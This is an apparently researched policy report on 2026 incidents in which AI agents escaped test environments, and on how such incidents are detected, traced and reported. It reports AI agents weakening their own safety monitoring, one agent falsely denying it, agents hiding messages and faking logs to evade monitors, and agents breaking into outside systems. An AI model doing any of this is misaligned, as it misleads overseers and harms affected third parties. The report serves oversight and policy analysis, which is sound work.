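Anthropic also reported the May and August visa applications to the government, and disclosed them publicly in October. If Anthropic had noticed the May applications promptly, it could have blocked the State Department's website before August, so it probably either missed them or didn't realise what they were.

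OpenAI traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents, and the news probably came out the same month. *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) says the summer's disclosures began with an OpenAI case in July, presumably this one. Anthropic made the first of its own on July 30. GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, says the voluntary investigations that followed produced concrete lessons but were too limited to answer some important questions.

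An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". It isn't clear from these dates whether OpenAI's monitoring was slow to detect the breach or the company knew about it and was slow to tell the government.

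Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. British government testers reported a separate case.

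| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication | What the dates show overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia police tip | 7 to 13 weeks | Less than 3 weeks | About a week at most | 9 to 14 weeks from event to publication |
| Visa applications | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 4 to 5 months to publication for those sent in May, 1 to 2 months for August |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 2 to 4 months from event to notice |
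| Hugging Face | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably less than a month from event to publication |
| Anthropic's four intrusions | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Publication between July 30 and September 9 |

In Philadelphia, the only case where the three delays can be separated, detection took by far the longest. The repeated visa applications also suggest slow detection. The Medicare breach could be an exception, if OpenAI knew about it in June. Detection was probably quicker in the Hugging Face case because a break-in at a technology company is likely to set off alarms, whereas a false tip looks much like any other tip.

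One case is weak evidence, but the table probably understates the problem because it can't include undetected incidents. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. These researchers are guessing at what is possible, but companies with good monitoring could give a narrower range.

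### OpenAI's 19 published cases

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, and that most of them happened in May or June. Four of the 19 were first published in October. If any of those four happened in May or June, it took at least three months to reach the public.

The 19 cases are those OpenAI knew about and chose to publish, so they leave out any its monitors missed. Readers can't calculate a rate of misbehaviour from them without knowing how many times OpenAI's agents ran. ABC News (October 2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI described two more cases days later, on October 20. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

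A developer that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes what it finds will have a longer list than one that doesn't look, so OpenAI's list of 19 doesn't show that its agents are worse than those of a company that has published none. The list is more useful for finding recurring failures than for ranking companies.

### Noticing that something has happened

According to Johnson, METR president Chris Painter told Congress in October that frontier companies now rely almost exclusively on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. The federal guidance warns against relying on AI alone. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop favoured a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI.

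Human oversight can't simply mean reading more logs, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer runs agents a million times and 20 runs involve a serious breach. Staff who read 1,000 runs chosen at random have only about a 2% chance of seeing even one of the 20. An AI monitor that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs would find 18 of them, along with about 1,000 false alarms. Staff could check all of those alarms, but fewer than one in 50 would be real, and staff used to dismissing false alarms may well dismiss a real one too.

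Simple technical rules avoid some of this. If a test needs only one website, any attempt to reach another should raise an alarm, without a monitor having to judge the agent's intent. Such a rule would have caught the first visa application. It doesn't work for an agent that needs the open web for research, so the developer has to judge whether each of that agent's actions fits the task.

What a monitor catches also depends on the kind of harm it looks for. NSA (2026) lists unsanctioned network activity, data theft, and systems compromised through their vulnerabilities as examples of what control incidents can lead to. A monitor built mainly to recognise hacking could catch data theft and compromised systems but miss a false tip sent through an ordinary web form.

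Developers also need to test the monitors and protect them from the agents. The two cases OpenAI described on October 20 show why, since a monitor that an agent can weaken may fail just when it is needed. A drill could measure the longest delay in the table directly. Without warning the people on call, staff would have a test agent send a harmless, marked message to a dummy police website and time how long it took anyone to notice.

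### Reports from the people affected

The guidance advises developers to create inbound channels for affected third parties to report control incidents and send information about them. These channels need a different design from the flaw-reporting forms described earlier. A tester with a jailbreak knows which model it works on and can describe the steps, but a system administrator who finds an intruder in the network may know only the time, the network address the traffic came from and what the intruder accessed.

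A good channel would ask only for the time and address, without requiring an account with the developer or the model's name. Someone with access to the agents' logs would need to be on call at weekends, since an agent can do a lot of damage between Friday evening and Monday morning. That person would search the logs for the reported time and address, then reply even if nothing matched.

Even a perfect reporting channel at Anthropic would not have helped the Philadelphia police, because nothing about the tip gave them a reason to contact an AI company. Other victims may suspect an AI agent but not know which company's it is. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had agents escape from tests, so a victim would have had to ask at least four companies. A shared contact point could ask them all at once, much as the CERT Coordination Center does for flaws that affect several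 developers.

### Reconstructing what the agent did

Once a developer suspects an incident, it needs records made at the time. Hoefer says the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of the agents' actions, an analysis of the root cause and an after-action report. An investigator would need at least these records:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The agent's instructions and limits | Whether anyone directed the action |
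| Everything the agent read, including web pages and results from its tools | Whether planted text or a broken page led to the action |
| Model version, settings and surrounding software | Which other agents may have the same flaw |
| Each action, with its time and result | What happened, and in what order |
| Messages between agents, and notes left for later sessions | Whether several agents worked together |
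| Traffic through the network gateway | What left the test environment, and where it went |
| Passwords and keys the agent held or found | What the affected party has to change |
| Alerts, and what staff did about them | When the developer knew, or could have known |

In the visa case, the first two records would show that the model's task was to use the practice form and that the form failed to load. The action log would show the model finding the real form, and the gateway log would confirm that the application reached the State Department. Without the record of the failed page, an investigator might conclude that the model had ignored its instructions from the start and fix the wrong thing.

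The agent's explanation is a poor substitute for any of these. In one case OpenAI described on October 20, the agent falsely denied having weakened the monitoring. Logs should therefore be sent in real time to a system that the agent can't write to. This also resolves a conflict in the guidance between discarding test computers after each use and preserving evidence, because the logs will already be stored elsewhere.

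Developers also have to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents they discover late. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip between seven and thirteen weeks after the model sent it, so a company that deleted its records after 30 days could not have reconstructed the event. GovAI wants regulators to specify which data frontier developers must preserve. Long retention is easier to justify for internal tests than for products, where the logs contain customers' private conversations that are risky to store for long.

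It is also unclear who should examine the records. Johnson reports criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic for relying on a small group of little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to help respond to events like the Hugging Face break-in, when established incident response firms are available. Investigating a case like this requires both tracing an intruder through a network, which those firms know how to do, and working out why a model treated a real company as part of an exercise, which they have less experience of doing.

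### Tracing an agent to its developer

A victim usually sees only the last system that the traffic came from. That system may belong to a large cloud provider that rents computers to thousands of customers, and the agent may have passed through another compromised system first. An agent doesn't have to identify itself, and its actions can look like a person's. The 20 incomplete visa applications, for example, could have come from people who gave up halfway through the form.

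Recognising the model would not show who was running it. The same model may power one agent in its developer's laboratory, another at a testing contractor and thousands more at ordinary customers, and anyone could be running an open-weight model. A criminal could also disguise an attack as a runaway test to send investigators to the wrong company.

Firm attribution therefore needs records from both sides. The police have the text of the tip and the time it arrived, and the developer can search its outgoing traffic for the same text at the same time. A match on both would be very strong evidence. The search fails if the developer has deleted its logs, if a contractor holds them, or if the agent ran where nobody was recording. The guidance warns about that last possibility and tells developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run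 a model unmonitored.

GovAI wants rules that require more reliable attribution of agents. Each developer could provide this by sending all its test traffic from a published range of network addresses, or by having its gateway attach a signed label to each request. The gateway has to attach the label because an agent might leave it off. This attribution would have let the State Department see where the applications came from, and would have cost very little. But it would not identify agents that escaped the gateway, which are the most worrying.

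### Stopping the agent and starting again

The agencies advise developers to build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly, and to decide beforehand which events should trigger them. Before deleting anything, the developer should save a copy of the agent's working state. If the agent is still inside someone else's system, the developer should cut its connection first, even if some evidence is lost.

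Stopping the agent may not stop the harm. A password it copied still works, and a malicious package it uploaded remains available until the repository removes it. The developer can't change another company's passwords or delete files from its servers, so telling the affected party is part of containing the incident. A developer that waits to finish its investigation before telling anyone leaves the victim exposed.

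Under the guidance, developers should also strengthen their containment before they restart, and executives should take a personal part in the decision once they know the risks. Involving executives is sensible because the team running a delayed test has an interest in restarting it. In the case of the visa applications, fixing the practice form would have prevented a repeat of the same accident, but a different broken page could still have sent the model to a different real website. Limiting the model to listed destinations would have prevented both, and a restart should require that kind of fix.

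### Three kinds of notice

The affected party, the government and the public need different information at different times.

**Affected parties** should hear first, as soon as the developer has good reason to think that its agent was responsible. They need to know when the agent acted, what it reached or sent, which passwords or keys it may have obtained, and whom to call, but not why the model did it. In Philadelphia, the useful message was that a particular tip was false, and Anthropic could have sent that message the day it found out. An unexpected warning that an AI has broken into your network and that you should change your passwords sounds like a scam, so the developer should go through the victim's published security contact and offer a way to confirm the message.

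An early notice will sometimes be wrong, and the recipient will then spend a few days searching for an intruder who was never there. This usually does much less harm than leaving a stolen password in use. The developer can limit the wasted effort by stating how confident it is and which facts it has not yet confirmed.

Notifying the government lets officials connect events that look unrelated to each victim. The guidance creates channels for sharing information about incidents and near-misses with the three agencies, according to Hoefer, and a White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately. An immediate report can't contain a finished analysis, so a short first notice with later updates makes more sense than one complete document. OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, as GovAI notes. In three of the five cases above, the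 victim was a public body. A developer has to notify the agency that tracks AI incidents as well as the victim, even when the victim is a police department or a visa office.

Public notice can usually wait until the victim has fixed the vulnerability, and it should leave out anything that would help someone repeat the break-in. Sometimes it can't wait, because it is the only way to reach the people affected. Anyone might have downloaded the malicious package that Anthropic's model uploaded, and neither Anthropic nor the victim of the original test could have contacted everyone who did. This may be a common problem, since *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* argues that nearly all the agent incidents of 2026 ran through the software supply chain, the outside code that programs depend on. In such cases, the developer should warn the repository privately first, so that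 it can remove the package before the announcement draws attention to it.

A public account should also give the dates of the event, its detection, the notice and the publication. These dates are of no use to an attacker, and they would have filled most of the gaps in the table of delays. Companies may resist because, as Hoefer points out, a record of what engineers knew and when is useful to anyone suing the company.

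### Whether the guidance neglects victims

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance is written for developers, and only the eighth of its ten practices is mainly about affected parties, though the inbound channels in the second would also help them. All ten are voluntary, so a victim whose calls go unanswered can't use the guidance to demand a reply.

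However, counting practices gives too harsh a picture. The Philadelphia police lost far more time to slow detection than to slow notification, so better monitoring at Anthropic would have helped them more than any notification rule. Controls that keep an agent inside its test environment help potential victims most, because they prevent the harm.

The complaint is stronger about what happens after a breach. SANS, which trains security staff, has drawn up nine questions organisations can use to check their readiness. One is whether their plans cover a break-in by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. Another is whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or only say that they had found no sign of it. A site like Hugging Face badly needs that proof because its users download and run its files. The developer's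 logs of what its agent changed may be the best evidence available, but under voluntary guidance the developer decides whether to hand them over.

Planned work may not fill this gap. NIST intends to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, has a section on the responsibilities of "providers" and "consumers". The Philadelphia police were none of these, because they had not bought, installed or used the model that sent them the tip. The most useful additions for people in that position would be a right to be notified promptly, a named contact at the developer and a copy of the log entries that concern them.

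## Incident reports to governments and what is done with them

The federal guidance lets US developers decide whether to report an incident to the government. Three US states, the European Union and China require some reports, but their laws differ widely in what triggers one. For example, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, while California officials said their law didn't require a report.

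### Who has to report what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy its definition of a "critical safety incident" almost word for word. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. In all three states, a critical safety incident is one of four events:

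- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. As in SB 53's whistleblower rules, the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

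Only the last can happen without anyone being harmed, so the definition leaves out most events that created a risk but harmed no one. A California State Assembly committee's analysis nonetheless describes the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events".

The EU's AI Act has separate incident-reporting rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for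 AI built into regulated products. In practice, reporting under Article 73 will start on those dates too.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are mostly about content. Wei and Heim explain that companies must give users a way to report problems and tell the government about illegal content. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, cover all network operators and have much shorter deadlines.

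| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The four events above | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); a suitable authority, such as the police, for urgent cases | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
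| New York, RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if urgent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority if urgent | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Illinois | Developers of frontier models | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if urgent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; a suitable authority if urgent | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |
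| EU code, Commitment 9 | Signatories with the most capable models | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event; 5 for a breach | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No right to see reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that supply high-risk systems | Similar harms, but not cybersecurity breaches as such | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No right to see reports |
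| China, generative AI | Companies offering services to the public | Illegal content or illegal use | Promptly | Relevant authorities | No right to see reports |
| China, cybersecurity | Network operators | Incidents above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 for most others | Cyberspace regulator or, for critical infrastructure, its supervisor and the police | No right to see reports |

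The deadlines are hard to compare because they start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same test but also mentions 72 hours from a "determination", which a slow company might read as allowing it to wait for its lawyers. None of these deadlines would have helped with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, since Anthropic took weeks to notice it.

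All three states apply the duty to any developer that trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, but they can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. The penalties are modest. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it can fine. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations.

### Three events under these rules

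The first event in the table below is the Hugging Face break-in. In the second, which is hypothetical, thieves copy a frontier model's weights and, as far as anyone knows, do nothing with them. The third is an escape from internal testing that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an unreleased model got out of its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

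| Event | US state laws | EU code | Article 73 | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No, according to California officials; the other states use the same definition | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not, as the agents weren't a high-risk product | Cybersecurity rules would probably apply if the victim's network were in China |
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days | No | Probably, under the cybersecurity rules |
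| Escape during internal testing | Only if the model deceived its developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Unclear | No | Probably not |

The theft shows the main weakness of the state laws. If the thieves used the weights in an attack six months later and somebody died, the theft would become reportable, but by then it would be too late for the state to warn anyone. The EU code requires a report while officials can still help. But the code goes further than the Act, whose definition of a serious incident covers harm and disruption and doesn't mention stolen weights. A developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that it needn't report a theft that has harmed nobody.

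It is unclear whether the EU reporting duty covers the escape. A post on GitHub may not be a serious breach, and it is debatable how far the duty applies to a model that the developer hasn't yet released.

### Why California didn't require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, which is one of the kinds of conduct listed in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But nobody was killed or injured, and there was no sign of damage close to $1 billion.

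KQED gives another reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion in the text is narrower, covering only deception in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. SB 53's reporting form also has a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model, which would be pointless if the law excluded everything that happens inside a company.

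There was a reasonable case for reporting the break-in as deception. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If they did so to get around OpenAI's monitoring, the only remaining question would be whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR's report came out in late August, after Snow had spoken. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover all cyber incidents at AI companies. That is true, but it doesn't explain how the agency applied the deception test.

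GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities, probably because the code covers serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is injured. It is less clear whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline, which starts when a company learns that its model was involved.

OpenAI has since asked California to widen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The change would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. It wouldn't cover the visa applications or the false police tip, because in those cases the model sent information through forms open to anyone.

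### The federal process

In October 2026 the federal government set up its own reporting process, through the channels in the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. It covers both control incidents and near-misses, far more than the state laws do. The visa applications, the GitHub post and the break-in would all qualify, because a control incident doesn't have to injure anyone.

The process is voluntary, and Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that no federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Older laws that weren't written for AI cover some cases. A listed company must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. A company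 that finds alarming behaviour in a test may not have to disclose it. Members of Congress have proposed requiring developers to report attempts to evade human oversight, but Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

The state laws could give federal guidance legal force. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. Developers can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's rules, but a developer that does so violates state law if it fails to meet the document's standards. New York has a similar provision and would also receive a copy of each federal report. Illinois would accept only a federal scheme that includes independent audits, which the October guidance encourages but does not require. Even in California, the guidance might not qualify without a firm deadline.

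### What happens after a report arrives

A report under SB 53 need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Developers and members of the public can submit one confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. That is understandable, since the public may send in many complaints about ordinary chatbots, but a victim's report could be the only one the agency gets about an incident.

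The agency then has to triage the report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide by Singer, Bateman and colleagues to putting SB 53 into practice, lists triage among the choices California still has to make. It would make more sense for officials to ask whether the danger is continuing, how bad it could become and whether another company has the same weakness than to rank reports by the harm done so far, which would put stolen model weights last. When weights are stolen, officials would need to know within hours what the model can do and whether the thieves can run it.

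An investigation needs much more than the four items in the report. Investigators would want the records described earlier, such as the agent's instructions, what it read and what left the network. SB 53 gives Cal OES no explicit power to demand them. A developer may amend its report when it learns more but doesn't have to. New York's office is better placed, because the state's law lets it consider rules requiring further information after an incident.

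Follow-up means getting a repair plan from the developer, with dates, and checking that the developer carried it out. None of the three states requires this. The EU code goes further than the states and calls for updates every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must cover the cause and the developer's response.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2024 that incident reporting would help the government coordinate its response to major incidents, investigate their causes across industries and spot early signs of larger harms. These uses all depend on reports reaching people outside the agency that received them. California can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but SB 53 does not provide for warning other developers. CalMatters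 (2025) adds that officials may redact what legislators receive to protect trade secrets.

The first public summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's page *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may contain very little. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. If the summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing serious happened, companies failed to report it, or the threshold was too high. If it lists one, readers may be able to guess which company was involved, because so few companies train these models.

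### Learning and punishment

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system in terms of seven choices. The table below shows these choices for SB 53 and for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential American scheme.

| Choice | SB 53 | ASRS |
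|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Holding companies to account, and evidence for policy | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers and the public, to a state agency | Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Mainly safety, some security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Mostly actual harm | Hazards and near-misses |
| Enforcement | Mandatory for developers | Voluntary |
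| Anonymity | The agency knows who reported; the public doesn't | NASA knows at first, then removes the names |
| What follows | Review, referral, yearly summary | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database |

The goal of a reporting system affects most other design choices. A system meant for learning needs people to admit mistakes, while one meant for accountability may punish them for doing so. Wei and Heim found that few systems try to do both, and suggest building separate ones. The goal also affects who can see the reports. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats frontier AI as a matter of national security, along with nuclear power, aviation and some biological research. A regime designed to protect national security would probably share less with outsiders than one designed to help developers learn.

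The other industries also tend to collect reports through several channels. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. Pesticide reports come from farm workers, doctors, hospitals, poison control centres and others because the harm is so spread out. Wei and Heim expect AI to be at least as complicated. A state portal that relies mostly on reports from developers would miss a lot of what hospitals, police forces and small businesses see.

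### How aviation collects near-misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The FAA set up an incident reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, took over receiving the reports in 1976. It has since received more than two million.

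A pilot who descends too early, for example, can send NASA an account of what happened. Analysts read it and may phone the pilot with questions. They then remove anything that identifies the people involved. They date-stamp the part of the form with the pilot's name and return it as proof that the pilot filed a report. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The anonymized account goes into a database that anyone can search.

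If a pilot reports a mistake within ten days and the FAA learns of it some other way, the agency will generally impose no fine or suspension, as long as the pilot didn't break the rules deliberately and has no recent violations. FAA rules also prohibit the agency from using the report itself to punish the pilot. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

A similar scheme could work for staff at AI developers. An engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet, and noticed the mistake before an agent got out, may not want to tell a manager, let alone a regulator. A neutral body could take the report, remove identifying details and warn other developers to check the same setting.

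It would be harder to keep the engineer's identity secret, though. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, whereas only a handful of companies train the largest models, and each has its own tools. The body might have to combine several reports before publishing anything. Also, most of the evidence about an AI near-miss is in company logs, not in one person's memory. Confidential staff reports would therefore be a useful addition to company reports but couldn't replace them.

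### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database takes submissions of alleged incidents from members of the public, mostly based on news stories, so it doesn't depend on companies to report them. Editors decide which to include. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this "citizen reporting" and in 2024 found only two organisations actively doing it for AI. Anyone can read the entries, which makes the database more useful to outsiders than California's confidential reports. A developer can search it for failures like its own, and a journalist can check whether a company has had the same problem before.

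Wei and Heim think such databases are a good start but often lack the details needed to prevent similar incidents. For example, a news story about a chatbot encouraging someone's delusions may not give the model version or explain what the safeguards did. The database's main contributors come from civil society, with little involvement from industry or government, whereas a comparable database of American dam incidents draws on federal programmes, engineers and professional bodies. Eight of the nine industries in their study have reporting systems besides independent databases.

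The number of entries also can't show how often AI causes harm. Roughly,

$$\text{entries} = \text{uses} \times \text{harm rate} \times \text{share of harms recorded}$$

Suppose people use chatbots a billion times in one year, one use in a million causes harm, and the database records 10% of those harms, adding 100 entries. The next year, use triples, the harm rate halves, and the database records 20% of harms because journalists are more interested. It adds 300 entries, although each use is half as risky. The count could also fall while AI became more dangerous, if journalists lost interest.

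Counting one company's entries doesn't give an incident rate, because a famous company with many users attracts more coverage. NASA's aviation reports don't give a rate either, because pilots choose what to send. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many times people used a system and what share of the harms the researchers had probably missed. Developers know how often people use their own services, but nobody has a good estimate of the share of harms missed.

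### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, points out that the public learned of the year's incidents from their victims, independent researchers, AI companies and government testers. Because some places already required incident reports, GovAI concludes that the rules have important gaps. It makes seven recommendations, which the table compares with the current rules.

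| Recommendation | US state laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near-misses | Only certain kinds of deception | Only as background to a serious incident |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Included, but usually only if someone is harmed | Unclear for unreleased models |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | No | No |
| Make agents easier to trace to their developer | No | No |
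| Specify which data developers must keep | No list of incident data | Incident documentation for five years, but no detailed list of logs |
| Test safe harbours for candid, early reports | No | No |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | No repair plan; yearly summary | Reports cover the cause and response; no routine sharing with other developers |

Several of these proposals should be fairly uncontroversial. An investigation is impossible if the developer has deleted the logs, and a list of data to keep would cost much less than an investigation. Tracing agents and checking repairs would also have helped in the cases described earlier. Those on near-misses and independent investigation are more contested, because they would create more work and reveal more of what goes on inside companies.

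### Should developers have to report near-misses?

A duty to report near-misses could easily produce more reports than officials can read. Some researchers at AI companies guess that agents escaped from tests hundreds or thousands of times in the summer of 2026. If officials received 2,000 reports in three months and spent three hours on each, they would need about 13 full-time staff, which a national agency can afford. But the total would be far higher if companies had to report every alarm from their monitors, since the monitor in the earlier example produced about 1,000 false alarms per million runs.

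The definition therefore matters more than the principle. A sensible rule might require an individual report only when an agent reached an outside system without permission or defeated a control meant to stop it. Developers could just count the attempts that their controls blocked. Large developers already have to send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and could include these counts with little extra work. Under this rule, the GitHub post would need its own report, while a blocked attempt to reach GitHub would only be counted.

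If a report can lead to a fine, companies may report less candidly, or stop looking for near-misses so that they have none to report. GovAI's proposed safe harbours would help, provided they protect the honest report but don't always protect the conduct it describes. A company that reports the same broken control four times without fixing it shouldn't keep its protection.

Deciding how much to keep secret is a more serious problem. A collection of near-miss reports would show attackers which controls fail and how, and developers fear that rivals would learn about unreleased models. All three states already exempt critical incident reports from public records requests, and they could do the same for near-misses. But if the agency never shares anything, other developers will repeat the same mistakes, as TWA's pilots did. The agency should publish the type of failure and the fix, and leave out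 the company, the model and any working method of attack.

On balance, there is a good case for mandatory reports if only a narrow set of incidents must be reported. Voluntary sharing has been fairly tested in 2026, and much of what the public knows came from companies that chose to disclose it. But a company with something to hide would stay silent, and outsiders can't tell that silence from a good safety record.

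### Should someone independent investigate?

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but it limited what they could examine. Mission Local reports that the investigators could look at only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

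The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents discovered a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. This is valuable evidence about how agents behave together, and it shows that an outside investigation can work without leaking the company's secrets. But the investigators couldn't establish what OpenAI knew in May or why the tests continued. A company has an interest in leaving such questions out, so an investigator for the public needs the power to ask them.

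Government investigations after the fact don't fill this gap well. California's attorney general has announced one, and members of Congress have demanded records from OpenAI with little success, according to Mission Local. A company facing a possible penalty will have lawyers check every answer. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately from the FAA, which enforces the rules. The board has legal power to obtain evidence, but its purpose is to prevent future accidents, and the law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of damages suits.

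An AI equivalent wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose 12 incidents a year were serious enough to investigate, and each took five people two months. That would be 120 person-months of work a year, enough for ten full-time investigators. The experts would be expensive, and some cases would take much longer, but the developers could pay. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for running their reporting systems. Paying through a public body would also stop a developer from choosing its own investigator.

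Narrow criteria for investigations would prevent overload here too. An investigation seems justified when an agent breaks into someone else's system, when a developer misses a serious incident for more than a month, or when a failure recurs after a supposed fix. The GitHub post probably wouldn't qualify, but the visa applications probably would because they happened in May and again in August.

Delay may be a bigger problem than cost. Aviation investigations often take a year or more, and a developer may have replaced its model several times by then. To deal with this, the Safety Board usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, and an AI investigator could do the same. A late finding about how a company supervises its tests would still be useful, because the company will probably test its next model in much the same environment.

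Investigators would also see security flaws, customers' data and details of unreleased models. They should keep these confidential, but the company alone shouldn't decide what counts as confidential. It could ask investigators to remove a passage, and they could refuse if the passage was merely embarrassing. The date when staff first saw warning signs, for example, might fall into that category.

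## Which components auditors need to see, and what each reveals

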